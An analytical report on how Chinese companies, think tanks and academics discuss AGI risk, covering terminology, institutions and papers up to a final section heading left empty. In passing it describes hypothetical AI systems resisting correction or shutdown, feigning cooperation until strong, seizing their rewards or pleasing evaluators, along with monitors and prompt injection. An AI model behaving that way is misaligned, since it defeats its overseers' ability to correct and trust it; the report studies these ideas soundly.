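# Chinese Industry and Think-Tank Views on AGI Risk

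## Who in China writes about the risks of AGI, and in what terms?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Scientists disagree about how near it is and whether it would endanger humanity, and Chinese institutions have joined that debate. Sheehan (2024) dated the first public concern among China's elite scientists to about 2020 and found that it grew quickly after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 (*China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*). In September 2026, Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, led an issue of its newsletter *AI Safety in China* with the news that the country's AI regulator had flagged the risk of losing control of AI.

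The people who write about AGI risk in China include lawyers in a company's policy department, engineers at a ministry's think tank, and professors who sit on government committees. Their employers affect what they can say in public, and foreign readers can misunderstand them because a few Chinese words translate badly.

### The vocabulary

| Term | Usual Chinese | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | 通用人工智能; in some older papers 强人工智能 ("strong AI") | AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks |
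| Superintelligence (ASI) | 超级智能 | AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual field |
| Existential risk | 生存风险 | A risk of human extinction, or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects |
| Loss of control | 失控 | A situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system |
| Misuse risk | 滥用风险 | Harm from people who use AI deliberately, for example in cyberattacks or to make biological weapons |
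| Value alignment | 价值对齐 | Making an AI system's behaviour fit human intentions and values |
| Open-weight model | 开放权重模型, or loosely 开源 ("open source") | A model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify |

The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, literally means "general-purpose AI", which has a much more modest sense in English. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) uses the English phrase for any model or system that can perform a wide variety of tasks, which today's chatbots already do. A Chinese paper on the risks of 通用人工智能 may therefore be about products on sale now or about a machine that nobody has built.

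Some authors make it at least partly clear what they mean by AGI. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a late-2024 survey of government-linked AI safety bodies, describes a laboratory under the industry ministry that announced a testing system for 通用人工智能 and wrote "AGI" beside it in English. The laboratory's definition lists generalization, evolution, autonomy, creativity, learning and judgment, and current models might meet all six criteria if these are interpreted generously. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance and Alibaba Group, in their joint draft *全球人工智能治理与中国方案* ("Global AI Governance and the Chinese Approach"), treat "strong AI" and AGI as the same thing and present large language models as the start of a leap towards it.

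Open-weight release matters in China because leading developers there release their models this way. In China Daily's *Alibaba Cloud ramps up efforts in open-source AI* (2025), Ye Jieping, a vice-president of Alibaba Cloud, said that Alibaba had opened its Qwen models across every size and type of data. Once others have copies of a model, its developer cannot recall them or switch them off.

### The standard argument for existential risk

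Most Western writers start from the following argument. Developers are building systems that grow better at pursuing goals, and such a system may one day outperform people at planning, persuasion, programming and designing further AI. Nobody can reliably specify a system's goals or check which goals training has given it, so they may differ from ours. Whatever its goals, a system will usually achieve more of them if it stays switched on, keeps those goals unchanged and gains resources, so it would have a reason to resist correction. If it were more capable than its overseers, it might succeed, and people could not undo the mistake.

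Critics dispute each step. Some doubt that such systems are close, and others expect tests and gradual deployment to expose bad goals while people can still fix them. Sheehan notes a third complaint, that speculation about catastrophe distracts from present harms such as biased sentencing algorithms. Misuse is a separate route to disaster because a person supplies the bad goal. Bengio and colleagues class loss of control as a malfunction, and cyberattacks and biological weapons as malicious use.

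The argument began in the West, but its public supporters now include prominent Chinese scholars. In October 2023 Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua scholar of technology policy, co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* with the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The paper warned that unchecked progress could end in "the marginalization or extinction of humanity", as quoted by Sheehan.

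### One word for safety and security

Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), where English has "safety" and "security". Senior officials have for years repeated a stock phrase, 确保人工智能安全、可靠、可控. A translator can put it into English in two ways:

- Ensure that AI is **safe**, reliable and controllable.
- Ensure that AI is **secure**, reliable and controllable.

The first could come from an engineer who wants to stop a model from harming its users, while the second sounds like a ministry worried about hackers and foreign suppliers. Sheehan judges that, for most of the phrase's history, the context pointed to national security and sovereign control over the technology. "Controllable" adds to the ambiguity because it can mean the state's control over an industry or human control over a machine.

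Professional translators also disagree about whether to write "safety" or "security". In February 2024, TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity and AI safety standards, issued a document on generative AI. Its official English title uses "security requirements", but Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated the same words as "Safety Requirements", according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*. Sheehan and Jeffrey Ding, the translator of ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, both write "safety/security" where the sense is unclear.

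Context sometimes helps show what *anquan* means. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*, translated as "safety" in the official English version. Sheehan noted that the clause came in a passage on public security, after food and drug safety and biosafety, while a separate section dealt with AI-generated content. He concluded that the leaders had large-scale threats to the public in mind, though he could not tell which ones.

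*Anquan* also has a political sense. Alex Colville's *How China Sees AI Safety* (China Media Project, 2025) examines standards released in March 2025 by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The standards list 31 safety risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top, and require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and refresh it every month. In sample questions from a body that helped draft the standards, the democratization of Taiwan counts as a threat to national unity. Colville infers that when Chinese companies pledge "AI safety", they mainly mean a Party-led programme that puts political security first.

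His evidence is good on what the regulator tests but weaker on what a particular scientist means, because a standard for chatbot output doesn't show whether an author who warns of 失控 (loss of control) is worried about machines or about censorship. The narrower terms in the table are a better guide than *anquan*. For example, a warning that people may be unable to shut a system down is hard to read as political.

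### Who pays, and who may disagree

Grünberg and Stec (2024), in *Whispering advice, roaring praises*, a study for the Berlin institute MERICS, counted more than 1,900 Chinese think tanks and judged that almost no room remained for truly independent ones under Xi Jinping. *China's think tanks need to do more* (2025) similarly reports that experts told the *South China Morning Post* the institutes were giving Beijing fewer "constructive comments". Hayward (2018) argues that Western observers make too much of independence and overlook real contests inside these institutes, which in the case she studied were over the influence of domestic and foreign capital on the state.

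Her objection is somewhat persuasive for AGI. Sheehan found that Party documents gave mixed signals about which AI risks they covered, and an author can hardly contradict an official position that isn't settled. A professor who calls AGI distant and one who calls it urgent can both claim to support official policy. An author who attacked the inclusion of political censorship in *anquan* presumably could not.

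**Company research institutes.** The Tencent Research Institute (TRI) is the social-science and policy research arm of Tencent, which runs the messaging service WeChat. Porchlight Books' *Caict* includes a description of it as "a public strategy research unit of Tencent", and the institute lists its fields as law and policy, digital society and the industrial economy. Its chairman, Guo Kaitian, has overseen Tencent's public policy, legal affairs and public relations since 2007, according to HKUST's *Mr. Kaitian GUO (Leon Guo)*. A Stanford Law School biography of its dean, Jason Si, also lists him as Director of Public Policy. TRI's researchers thus answer to the people who manage Tencent's relations with government. Their arguments may be sincere, but they are unlikely to call for rules that would severely harm Tencent.

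AliResearch does similar work for Alibaba and dates from April 2007, according to Knoema's *Ali Research Institute*. Alibaba also reaches officials through universities. For example, the joint draft on global governance carried the names of both Alibaba and a Tsinghua institute with good connections to policymakers.

**AI developers.** Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent fund their models from much larger businesses. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, while Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, raised money from outside investors. All of them need the state's consent to reach the Chinese public, because a company must file a model with the CAC and meet its standards before launch, as China Media Project explains. Companies have also contributed to those standards, including ten of the 17 that signed a safety pledge in December 2024.

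Chinese technology executives say little in public about AGI risk. Sheehan says that American technology bosses often dominate policy debate, while Chinese business leaders are less eager and less able to shape it. In 2024 he also found that the leading Chinese companies had published relatively little safety research. A Chinese developer's silence is therefore weak evidence that its staff see no danger.

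**State think tanks and standards bodies.** The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is part of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Its experts help draft policy and legislation, and their articles often set out the ministry's position, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*. CAICT also tests AI products, and by March 2024 it had evaluated more than 60 models from over 30 organizations, some of which wanted a good score to show customers. It also leads the AI Industry Alliance of China (AIIA), which had more than 500 members in 2021. TC260 is part of the national standards body, and its documents specify what companies should test for. CnAISDA, China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, launched in February 2025.

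CAICT fits Grünberg and Stec's category of "official" think tanks, which have the most direct influence on policy and the most tightly controlled research. Such institutes may debate quite critically, but only for internal readers. Leaders can also commission a study, or comment on one in writing, through a system known as *pishi* (批示). Leaders may therefore have chosen a report's topic, and a mild public report may have a blunter internal version.

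**University centres and state-backed laboratories.** Xue Lan leads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, is its honorary president. Beijing's city government and the science ministry fund the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which builds large models and hosts a major annual conference. Shanghai AI Lab also has government backing. Its main task is to support Chinese industry, but *Chinese AISI Counterparts* credits it with several safety benchmarks. Peng Cheng Lab, led by the computer scientist Gao Wen, has close links to the military.

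These bodies have more freedom than a ministry's own staff, within limits that their parent institutions set. Grünberg and Stec give the example of an institute at Renmin University that is mostly privately funded. The university's Party committee probably does not interfere with the institute's research topics, but it can veto activities and start disciplinary proceedings. Some mission statements also reflect official goals. Tsinghua University says its Institute for Intelligent Society will serve "China's major strategic needs" and speed up the development of general AI.

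Academics are nevertheless the most influential group outside government. They fill the state's advisory committees, and Gao has led a Politburo study session on AI. They can evidently disagree in public, even when they head state-backed laboratories, as Gao and Zhou Bowen do. Sheehan reports that at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, Gao described AGI as a distant possibility, while Yao and Zhou, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, called for an urgent shift of research towards safety.

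Not every university publication carries such weight. Two research assistants wrote *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* (Liu and Yuan, 2026), a Fudan University centre's February 2026 response to the international safety report, so calling it "Fudan's view" would be an overstatement.

Concordia AI is the best known of the very few independent bodies in China that write about AGI risk. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* calls it a social enterprise, a term that doesn't indicate who funds it. It advises both developers and officials. In 2024 it worked with CAICT, through the AIIA, to collect examples of good risk management for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at the time). One of its staff, Kwan Yee Ng, belongs to the writing group of the international safety report. Concordia AI also runs its own tests, and in May 2026 it reported that protection against misuse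 was improving across frontier models while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

Concordia AI can evidently publish bad news about AI models, but publishing bad news about a ministry would be riskier. According to Grünberg and Stec, non-official think tanks must find a government sponsor that reviews their events, staff and foreign contacts, and they can lose their registration if the sponsor withdraws. Unirule, a respected economics institute that five professors founded in 1993 to promote market reform, had to close in 2019. Concordia AI is a social enterprise, so the registration rules may not apply to it, but it works in the same political climate and needs the goodwill of the state bodies whose documents it translates for foreign readers.

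## How was AGI risk discussed in China before ChatGPT?

Western books about superintelligence were reaching Chinese readers by 2016. *Chinese edition of Technological Singularity comes at right time* (Yang, 2016), a China Daily article, covered the translation of a book by the British author Murray Shanahan, who insisted that he was speculating seriously about the future, not writing science fiction. Two months earlier, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) reports that two professors who advised on the government's AI strategy called the match a "Sputnik moment".

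The State Council, China's cabinet, published that strategy in July 2017, promising AI laws, ethical norms and a way of assessing security by 2025 to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable" (as translated in MERICS's *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*). Ding found no further detail on safety in the strategy. In a 2019 interview, the Future of Life Institute's *China's AI Superpower Dream with Jeffrey Ding*, he pointed to passages that raise concerns about alienation between humans and robots, and suggested that they could be read as anticipating a conflict between human and AI goals. That reading is generous, since "alienation" could as easily refer to people preferring the company of machines.

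Few people in China took part in the Western debate. In his 2018 report, Ding counted one person from a Chinese institution among the more than 150 attendees of the 2017 Asilomar conference on beneficial AI, and none among the 37 researchers whom the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, had funded to work on AI safety. Only three of the 3,462 AI and robotics researchers who signed the institute's letter against autonomous weapons worked at Chinese institutions, all at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. These figures measure contact with Western organizations and are weak evidence of what people were writing in Chinese.

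### The book by Tencent and CAICT

In November 2017, TRI, two other Tencent units and CAICT's Internet Law Research Center published a book on AI as a "national strategic initiative". Ding told McKinsey that the book was 500 pages long and that his newsletter, ChinAI, grew out of the chapters he translated and emailed to colleagues. An English edition, Tencent Research Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), has 32 chapters on subjects including the AI industry and competition between countries.

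*Artificial Intelligence* briefly discusses superintelligence in its opening chapter. Under the heading "The Threat of AI", it says that a strong AI system might be far wiser than humanity and bring unimaginable risks. It lists this worry after the loss of jobs and illustrates the fear of uncontrolled AI with the films *Metropolis* and *Terminator*.

Earlier in the chapter, they argue that AGI, if it ever becomes possible, must come with machine consciousness, which they call "relatively distant" for the current kind of AI. On this view, the dangers of AGI are distant too. Under the standard Western argument, AGI could be dangerous without consciousness, because it would only need to be good at pursuing goals.

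The chapter also reports an online survey that TRI ran in May and June 2017. Among the 2,968 respondents, 82.6 percent of those who called themselves very knowledgeable about AI expected it to have a positive effect on society, compared with 59.3 percent of those who said they understood little. The chapter suggests that poor understanding may lead to an "ignorant fear" of AI, but the survey can't establish this, because people who already like AI may learn more about it. The chapter acknowledges that the sample, which was two-thirds male and highly educated, doesn't represent China.

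Ding's report describes a more cautionary chapter, which discusses the Asilomar AI Principles in detail and calls for "strong regulations" and "controlling spells" for AI. The second phrase probably renders 紧箍咒, the spell in the novel *Journey to the West* that tightens a band around the Monkey King's head when he misbehaves. The principles came out of the 2017 conference, and the last is that superintelligence should benefit all of humanity. TRI and CAICT were therefore discussing a text on superintelligence within a year of its publication.

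The Asilomar Principles are the only Western source on AI risk that Ding identifies in the book. He also cites *Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, but as his own source on AGI risk, so the citation is not evidence that TRI or CAICT relied on Bostrom. Ding worked at Bostrom's institute and wanted to dispel a belief that China had little or no discussion of AI safety, which gave him a reason to select the passages in the Chinese book that expressed the most concern.

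Another chapter gives a different reason to care about AI ethics. It calls for China to go from follower to leader in AI legislation and in responding to the problems AI causes. Ding takes this as a bid for the "strategic high ground". Leading on these issues can serve both safety and national advantage, but the chapter doesn't settle which should take priority if they conflict.

Participants disagreed at the book's launch seminar, which CAICT hosted. Shen Weixing, dean of Tsinghua's law school, said people should embrace AI rather than worry about it excessively, while Li Guobin, who headed a Beijing institute for communication law, wanted scholars to address legal problems before they arose. Their disagreement was about law, and neither man's reported remarks concern superintelligence.

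### Tencent's "ethical ark"

Pony Ma, Tencent's founder and chief executive, spoke about AI's risks at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in September 2018. *Tencent's Pony Ma Calls For New AI Safeguards at Global Industry Forum* (Xu, 2018) reported that Ma expected "unprecedented challenges" and said traditional security methods had to change. Late that year he proposed that AI should be available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable. According to the Tencent Research Institute, its dean, Jason Si, turned the four words into the English acronym ARCC, pronounced "ark", and compared the framework to Noah's Ark.

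Most of ARCC deals with ordinary products. "Available" means that AI should reach as many people as possible and treat them fairly. "Reliable" means that a system has passed rigorous tests and can withstand cyberattacks. "Comprehensible" means that companies should explain a system's decisions where appropriate, though they need not disclose the algorithm.

TRI mentions AGI once, under "controllable". After calling for effective human control and for limits on where people use AI, it adds, as a precaution, that any future AGI or superintelligence should serve humanity's interests. This is close to the last Asilomar principle, which TRI may well have borrowed. TRI doesn't say how to achieve this goal, who would check that a future system served humanity, or what Tencent should do if nobody could tell.

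The World Economic Forum's *These rules could save humanity from the threat of rogue AI* (2019), which TechNode (2019) also ran, presented ARCC to foreign readers. It says that humans must always be in charge, but that fear of extinction by AGI shouldn't stop people from pursuing a better future with new technology. It also says that the benefits should substantially outweigh the risks and that precautions should cover "foreseeable risks". That rule is sensible for a medical scanner or a driverless car, but it works badly for extinction, because people can't learn from the first failure and the most worrying behaviour of a superintelligent system may be the hardest to foresee.

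Tencent Research Institute's *Tencent AI and ethics* (2020), a set of slides from April 2020, restated the framework. It kept the line on AGI and superintelligence, and another slide listed AGI among the next steps for AI. TRI also promised "value-aligned" AI, which it then took to mean designing products around users' wellbeing, fair algorithms and control over personal information. TRI's publications since 2023 use the term in a sense closer to the Western one. Tencent's principles therefore addressed AGI only marginally, and they required nothing specific of the company.

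Other Chinese principles of the period were similarly broad. More than 30 academic and industry organizations produced the 2018 white paper in DigiChina's *Excerpts from China's 'White Paper on Artificial Intelligence Standardization'* (2018). Ding recalled in his interview with the Future of Life Institute that under the white paper's principles, AI's design goals should match the interests and morals of most humans. In May 2019 Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu endorsed the Beijing AI Principles alongside leading universities. The aims of those principles include alignment with human values, according to Digital Watch's *Chinese institutes and companies launch Beijing AI Principles*. Ding thought that words such as "controllable" could carry over to AGI, but he warned that such statements are ineffective unless somebody enforces them or funds research. He expected Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba to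 pursue profits behind the scenes, as Google and Microsoft did.

At least one Chinese scholar wrote much more directly about extinction. Ding's *The Bostrom of China?* summarizes an essay by Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the state-run Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who treated superintelligence as an existential risk. Zhao wanted energy so plentiful that humans and machines wouldn't need to compete for it, and a device that would destroy any AI system that tried to rewrite its own program. He also argued for a new world politics based on the old Chinese idea of *tianxia*, "all under heaven". By 2018, a state-employed scholar could evidently discuss the subject in public.

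### The 2021 paper by Liu, Huang, Gao and others

The fullest technical treatment was *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2021), published in the Chinese Academy of Engineering's journal. It set out where the dangers of AGI would come from and how to guard against them. The last two of its seven authors were Huang Tiejun, who led the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and Gao Wen, the head of Peng Cheng Lab. The paper was funded by an Academy project on making AI secure and 自主可控, literally "autonomous and controllable". This phrase usually refers to independence from foreign technology, so the study of how machines might escape human control was part of a programme to reduce China's reliance on other countries' technology.

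The paper uses the older term for AGI, 强人工智能, to mean a set of systems that can handle many kinds of intelligent behaviour, whereas narrow AI needs a separate system for each. It says the concept also emphasises consciousness and values. The paper criticises Chinese academia and industry for caring more about developing AI than about making AGI safe, and says China is behind other countries in AGI safety research.

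They trace the risk to three sources:

1. **Models that nobody can explain.** If people can't explain how a system works, they can't confirm that nothing else has affected its objective. The authors give the example of a medical system that runs on a computer modelled on the brain. Doctors could estimate how often its diagnoses were right, but they wouldn't know which factors it had considered.
2. **Unreliable algorithms and hardware.** A European rocket failed because a number had more digits than its hardware could handle, and a false assumption in software contributed to a stock-market crash on Wall Street. The authors expect AGI to have such faults too, and to attract hackers.
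3. **Autonomous consciousness that nobody can control.** People would control the first version of an AGI, but it could then design the rules for its own development. Each version would be better at making the next, until the system was far beyond human understanding. The authors think that a conscious AGI would also raise the question of whether it was a person or property.

The paper then proposes assessing an AGI by its capability, motivation and behaviour. For capability, it borrows an image from the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which tasks form a landscape, with those hardest for computers on the highest ground, and the sea rises as machines improve. The critical point comes when machines become able to design AI.

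The question about motivation is whether the system will keep obeying. The paper sees no need to worry while AI is weak, but says it is hard to predict what a conscious AI would do once it surpassed people in everything. It also argues that behaviour is difficult to judge because an AGI could adapt its strategy to its situation, so good conduct in early tests wouldn't show that it would be reliable later. This is the paper's strongest point, since it undermines the usual way of checking software. But the paper offers no measurements or thresholds, and its "assessment system" is a list of questions.

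Their proposed defences begin at the research stage, where they want developers to make models easier to explain, adopt common standards for design, training, data and security, and restrict a system's basic values. They doubt that anyone can control the reasoning inside a complex network, so they would set explicit rules for its actions and have a separate monitor interrupt any action that breaks them.

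Once AGI is in use, the paper recommends measures against deepfakes, design errors and malicious components from outside suppliers. It also wants developers to choose the system's motives in advance, and it discusses four ways to do so:

- **Direct specification:** write down rules or goals. Rules need definitions of "harm" and "human", and a machine told to make people smile might stimulate their facial muscles.
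- **Domesticity:** limit the system's ambitions so that it restrains itself.
- **Augmentation:** start with an agent whose motives are acceptable and make it more intelligent. Its motives may not survive the change.
- **Indirect normativity:** specify a process by which the AI works out the right standards for itself.

All four, along with the example of the smile, come from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. So does the "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong. Like the book, the paper says the "default result" of an uncontrolled intelligence explosion "will inevitably be catastrophic". Sheehan notes that the arguments weren't especially novel and that the paper mattered because of Gao's influence in science and politics.

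Liu and colleagues depart from Bostrom on consciousness. Bostrom argues that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to resist correction, whether or not it is conscious. Liu and colleagues don't use this argument, and it is unclear why their AGI would turn against people, except that it would be conscious and therefore independent. TRI and CAICT's book had linked AGI to consciousness in the same way. If this link is a mistake, someone waiting for signs of consciousness could miss a capable system that has none.

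They are also more hopeful about giving machines human values. They call evolutionary algorithms, which generate many candidates and keep the best scorers, a feasible way to do this, and they think an AI could accumulate values through reinforcement learning, in which it learns by earning rewards. Bostrom considered both methods unpromising because a candidate can score well without having the values its designers wanted, and a clever system that seeks rewards may take control of the rewards.

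Much of the rest of the paper is ordinary engineering and policy advice that owes little to Bostrom, such as setting standards, dealing with hackers and training more specialists. This advice fits awkwardly with the borrowed parts. The paper recommends research to help AGI "learn to learn" and develop a consciousness like ours, although it has named consciousness as a source of danger. It concludes that AGI should serve people passively and not learn on its own initiative, but then calls for a "controlled intelligence explosion", which is hard to imagine if the machine doesn't learn on its own initiative.

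The paper is good evidence that senior Chinese scientists knew Bostrom's argument and took it seriously by 2021. It is weaker evidence that they thought the danger was close. The paper suggests only that detailed study of human and animal brains might make a suitable design possible within 20 years, and Gao still called AGI a distant possibility in 2024.

### The 2021 ethical norms

The idea of human control entered government documents the same year. In September 2021, the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance, chaired by Xue Lan of Tsinghua, issued the "Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence", one of which was to ensure that AI is "always under human control". The committee's earlier principles, issued in June 2019 and translated in New America's *Chinese Expert Group Offers 'Governance Principles' for 'Responsible AI'*, had repeated the official phrase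 "safe/secure, reliable, and controllable" and said that AI should conform to human values and ethics.

Sheehan calls this the first hint that worries about frontier AI had entered policy discussion. The wording suits an advocate of AGI safety, and "human control" avoids the ambiguity of "controllable". But the same norm gives people the right to refuse an AI service, to stop interacting with it and to shut a system down at any time. These are mostly a customer's rights over a product. They depend on the off switch working, whereas Liu and colleagues worried that a machine might no longer obey.

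The norms were also soft law from a single ministry, as Sheehan points out, and didn't necessarily reflect what the Party's leaders thought. The binding rules China introduced over the following year covered recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The safety assessments they required were meant to stop politically sensitive content and protect citizens' economic and social rights. Extreme risks remained a marginal policy concern until ChatGPT appeared, and Xi Jinping adopted the committee's language on human control in October 2023.

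## What has the Tencent Research Institute written about AGI risk?

In 2024 the Tencent Research Institute (TRI) treated AGI risk mainly as a question of value alignment. Its publications that year presented alignment as making today's chatbots better products and as something that will also keep AGI safe. They covered only briefly how people might lose control of such a system. By 2026 one of TRI's senior researchers had rejected the whole concept, so the institute can't be said to hold a single view.

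TRI endorses some of this work more firmly than the rest. It co-published two collective reports in 2024 and put forward a slogan about AI in early 2026. Its dean, Jason Si, signed a policy article under his own name, but he is also a Tencent vice-president and much of the article promotes the company. The essay against value alignment is one researcher's first-person argument. Two philosophers at Fudan University wrote a short book about the slogan and stated that their views weren't TRI's. Articles from Tencent Technology, the company's news outlet, aren't TRI publications.

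### A report about security

The *Large Model Safety and Ethics Research Report 2024* came out in January 2024. TRI wrote it with Tencent's Zhuque Lab, a school at Tsinghua University, a laboratory at Zhejiang University and the team behind Tencent's Hunyuan language model, according to ChinAI's *Tencent Research Institute releases Large Model Security & Ethics Report* (2024). Jeffrey Ding translates *anquan*, which can mean safety or security, as "Security" in the ChinAI headline and "Safety" in the list of links for the same issue.

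The word "security" fits a good part of the report. Anderson (2024), in *Tencent Report*, lists protecting a model's source code and development environments among the main subjects. Ding recalled in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* that TRI and its co-authors also highlighted a list of ten critical vulnerabilities in language models. The non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) compiles the list for programmers. Its 2023 edition begins with prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the model will read.

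Most of these dangers come from an attacker, whereas in the standard argument for existential risk the danger comes from the model. The two overlap, because a thief who copies a model can strip out its safeguards. OWASP's 2023 list also warned of "excessive agency", which includes giving a system more permissions than its task requires. Removing the extra permissions limits the damage a system can do if it misbehaves for any reason.

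The report also discussed value alignment, the subject of Ding's next issue, *Tencent Res. Institute Tackles Value Alignment in Large Model Security & Ethics* (Ding, 2024). A few months later, Cao Jianfeng made the case for alignment in the last chapter of *2024大模型十大趋势* ("Ten Trends in Large Models, 2024"). TRI published this second report with Shanghai Jiao Tong University and three other parts of Tencent. In the preface, Si presents the ten trends as TRI's own and calls alignment a core issue for the safety and governance of large models.

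### Alignment as a product advantage

The title of Cao's chapter describes alignment as an important competitive advantage for large-model products and as something that matters to the future of AGI. Cao defines the alignment problem as how to keep a model's abilities and behaviour consistent with human values, goals, ethics and intentions. He thinks it becomes more pressing as models grow more like people and stop being purely passive tools. His argument does not involve consciousness, which TRI and CAICT's 2017 book had tied to AGI.

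Cao then gives what he calls a stricter definition, which is much narrower. He says the main purpose of alignment is to turn a large model into a safe, honest, useful and harmless assistant that doesn't produce harmful content or invent facts. A company can check most of that by reading a chatbot's answers, but the standard Western argument is about a system's goals, which may not be clear from its answers.

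He describes two methods. OpenAI used the first, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to make ChatGPT:

1. Developers train an initial model and fine-tune it on examples that reflect the values they want.
2. Human trainers score the model's answers.
3. The model learns through reinforcement to give answers of the kind that score well.
4. The developers repeat the process.

Cao calls RLHF a bottom-up method because the values come from many separate judgements. Anthropic's Constitutional AI is top-down, since its developers write a set of principles and the model scores its own answers against them. AI feedback then replaces much of the human trainers' work. Cao sees the two methods as different ways to build the same kind of assistant. He also lists supporting measures, including red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its faults), work on explaining how models reach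 their answers, ethics reviews and outside services.

Cao cites OpenAI's results as evidence that alignment works. After RLHF, GPT-4 scored 40 percent higher than GPT-3.5 on tests of truthfulness and was 82 percent less likely to respond to requests for prohibited content. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF, because OpenAI had also used human feedback on the GPT-3.5 model behind the first ChatGPT, as Cao's account of ChatGPT's success implies, and GPT-4 was a stronger model in other respects. Scores for truthfulness and refusal are also weak evidence of whether a system would let people switch it off.

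The argument is weakest where it moves from chatbots to AGI. RLHF depends on trainers who can tell a good answer from a bad one, and they may lose that ability once a system plans or programs far better than they do. A model can also learn to please its judges, a danger similar to one that Liu, Gao and their co-authors had seen in early tests of an AGI. Cao addresses neither problem. He concludes, reasonably, that alignment is crucial for controlling the risks that emerge in more powerful models, but he leaves open whether RLHF or Constitutional AI can achieve it.

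The chapter fills three pages of a report of more than 40, and little of it covers extreme risks. Cao is more interested in how AI changes ordinary life. Cao writes that as people hand decisions to machines, they face invented facts, discrimination and unemployment. As they turn to machines for affection, their ties to one another may weaken, and technologies such as brain-computer interfaces may create new inequalities between enhanced and unenhanced people. Cao mentions the fear that AI could escape control and threaten human survival only afterward, in one clause of a list that also includes deepfakes and energy use.

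Cao comes back to catastrophe once, when he describes what American companies do about it. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the work of OpenAI's Preparedness team, as they stood in 2024, developers assessed each more advanced model and delayed its release if the risk passed a set threshold. Anthropic had placed its Claude 3 model at ASL-2, the second of its safety levels, and so released it to the public. (Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.)

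Cao then lists Hunyuan's safety measures: prompt safety tests, attack exercises, source code protection and defences against infrastructure weaknesses. He also says that Tencent helps write national and industry standards. He doesn't give a level of risk at which Tencent would hold a model back. He says such thresholds helped OpenAI and Anthropic to compete, but doesn't say whether Tencent should adopt them.

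The commercial argument for alignment probably has some force inside a company, because it gives product managers a reason to pay for safety work. It fails wherever safety and sales conflict, and two other chapters of the same report contain examples. Bai Huitian's chapter on AI companions lists users' greater dependence on the AI as a benefit of better long-term memory, and a few lines later lists psychological dependence as an ethical problem. Cao, by contrast, thinks the first rule for such products should be to strengthen ties between people.

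The other example concerns open-weight models. In a chapter that draws on a collection of more than 100 such models, Yuan Xiaohui argues that openness is good for safety because engineers, ethicists and lawyers can examine a system together. That is an advantage, but Yuan doesn't discuss how anyone who downloads a model can also remove its safeguards. A company that releases open-weight models needs a threshold more than Anthropic does, because it can't recall them.

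### Si's advice to the government

Si was more openly sceptical about distant dangers when he advised the state. His article *Development trends of large models and Tencent's independent innovation practice* (Si, 2024) appeared in the *Bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences* in September 2024. Most of it describes Tencent's successes, such as the nearly 700 internal services that used Hunyuan and a training platform that could link more than 100,000 processors. Si doesn't mention AGI, loss of control or existential risk.

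Si ended with five recommendations. In the first three, he asked for support with data, computing power, talent and industrial applications. In the fourth, he said China should make its AI legislation a "development law" that helps companies achieve breakthroughs in core technologies and escape foreign "strangleholds" on supply. On safety, he thought the existing rules on content and data security were enough and that legislators shouldn't set up new barriers for the industry.

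In his fifth recommendation, Si urged the government to concentrate on the present and avoid "blindly magnifying" risks that might appear in the future. He also supported value alignment, and wanted the authorities to explore technical and managerial measures for it and to encourage guidelines, standards and technical specifications. He grouped alignment with the promotion of trustworthy products.

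The word "blindly" leaves some room for careful study of future risks, but Si's legal advice leaves less. Rules on content and data security cover what a chatbot may say and how a company handles information, so they are poorly suited to a model that deceives its testers or helps someone make a pathogen. Legislators who had followed his advice might have to write the relevant law during an emergency if such abilities appeared.

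Si revised the article on 30 August 2024, the month after the Party's leadership had called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*, so he may have hoped that officials would read this call narrowly. His position suited Tencent, because new legal requirements would have cost it money, while guidelines on value alignment would have recommended work it already claimed to do. He could still be sincere, since someone who expects models to remain controllable for decades might well prefer to wait before legislating. But Si doesn't explain why he expects future risks to be small.

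TRI's public events cover similar subjects. In May 2026 it held a forum, "Living with AI", with the law faculty of the University of Hong Kong, and Si gave a keynote. HKU Faculty of Law's *AI&S (AI & Society) Forum 2026* (2026) lists the main subjects as individual experience, changes in organizations and the future of employment. These are serious matters for a company whose products reach most of China, and they are also much safer for its policy staff to discuss than human extinction.

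### A researcher's case against value alignment

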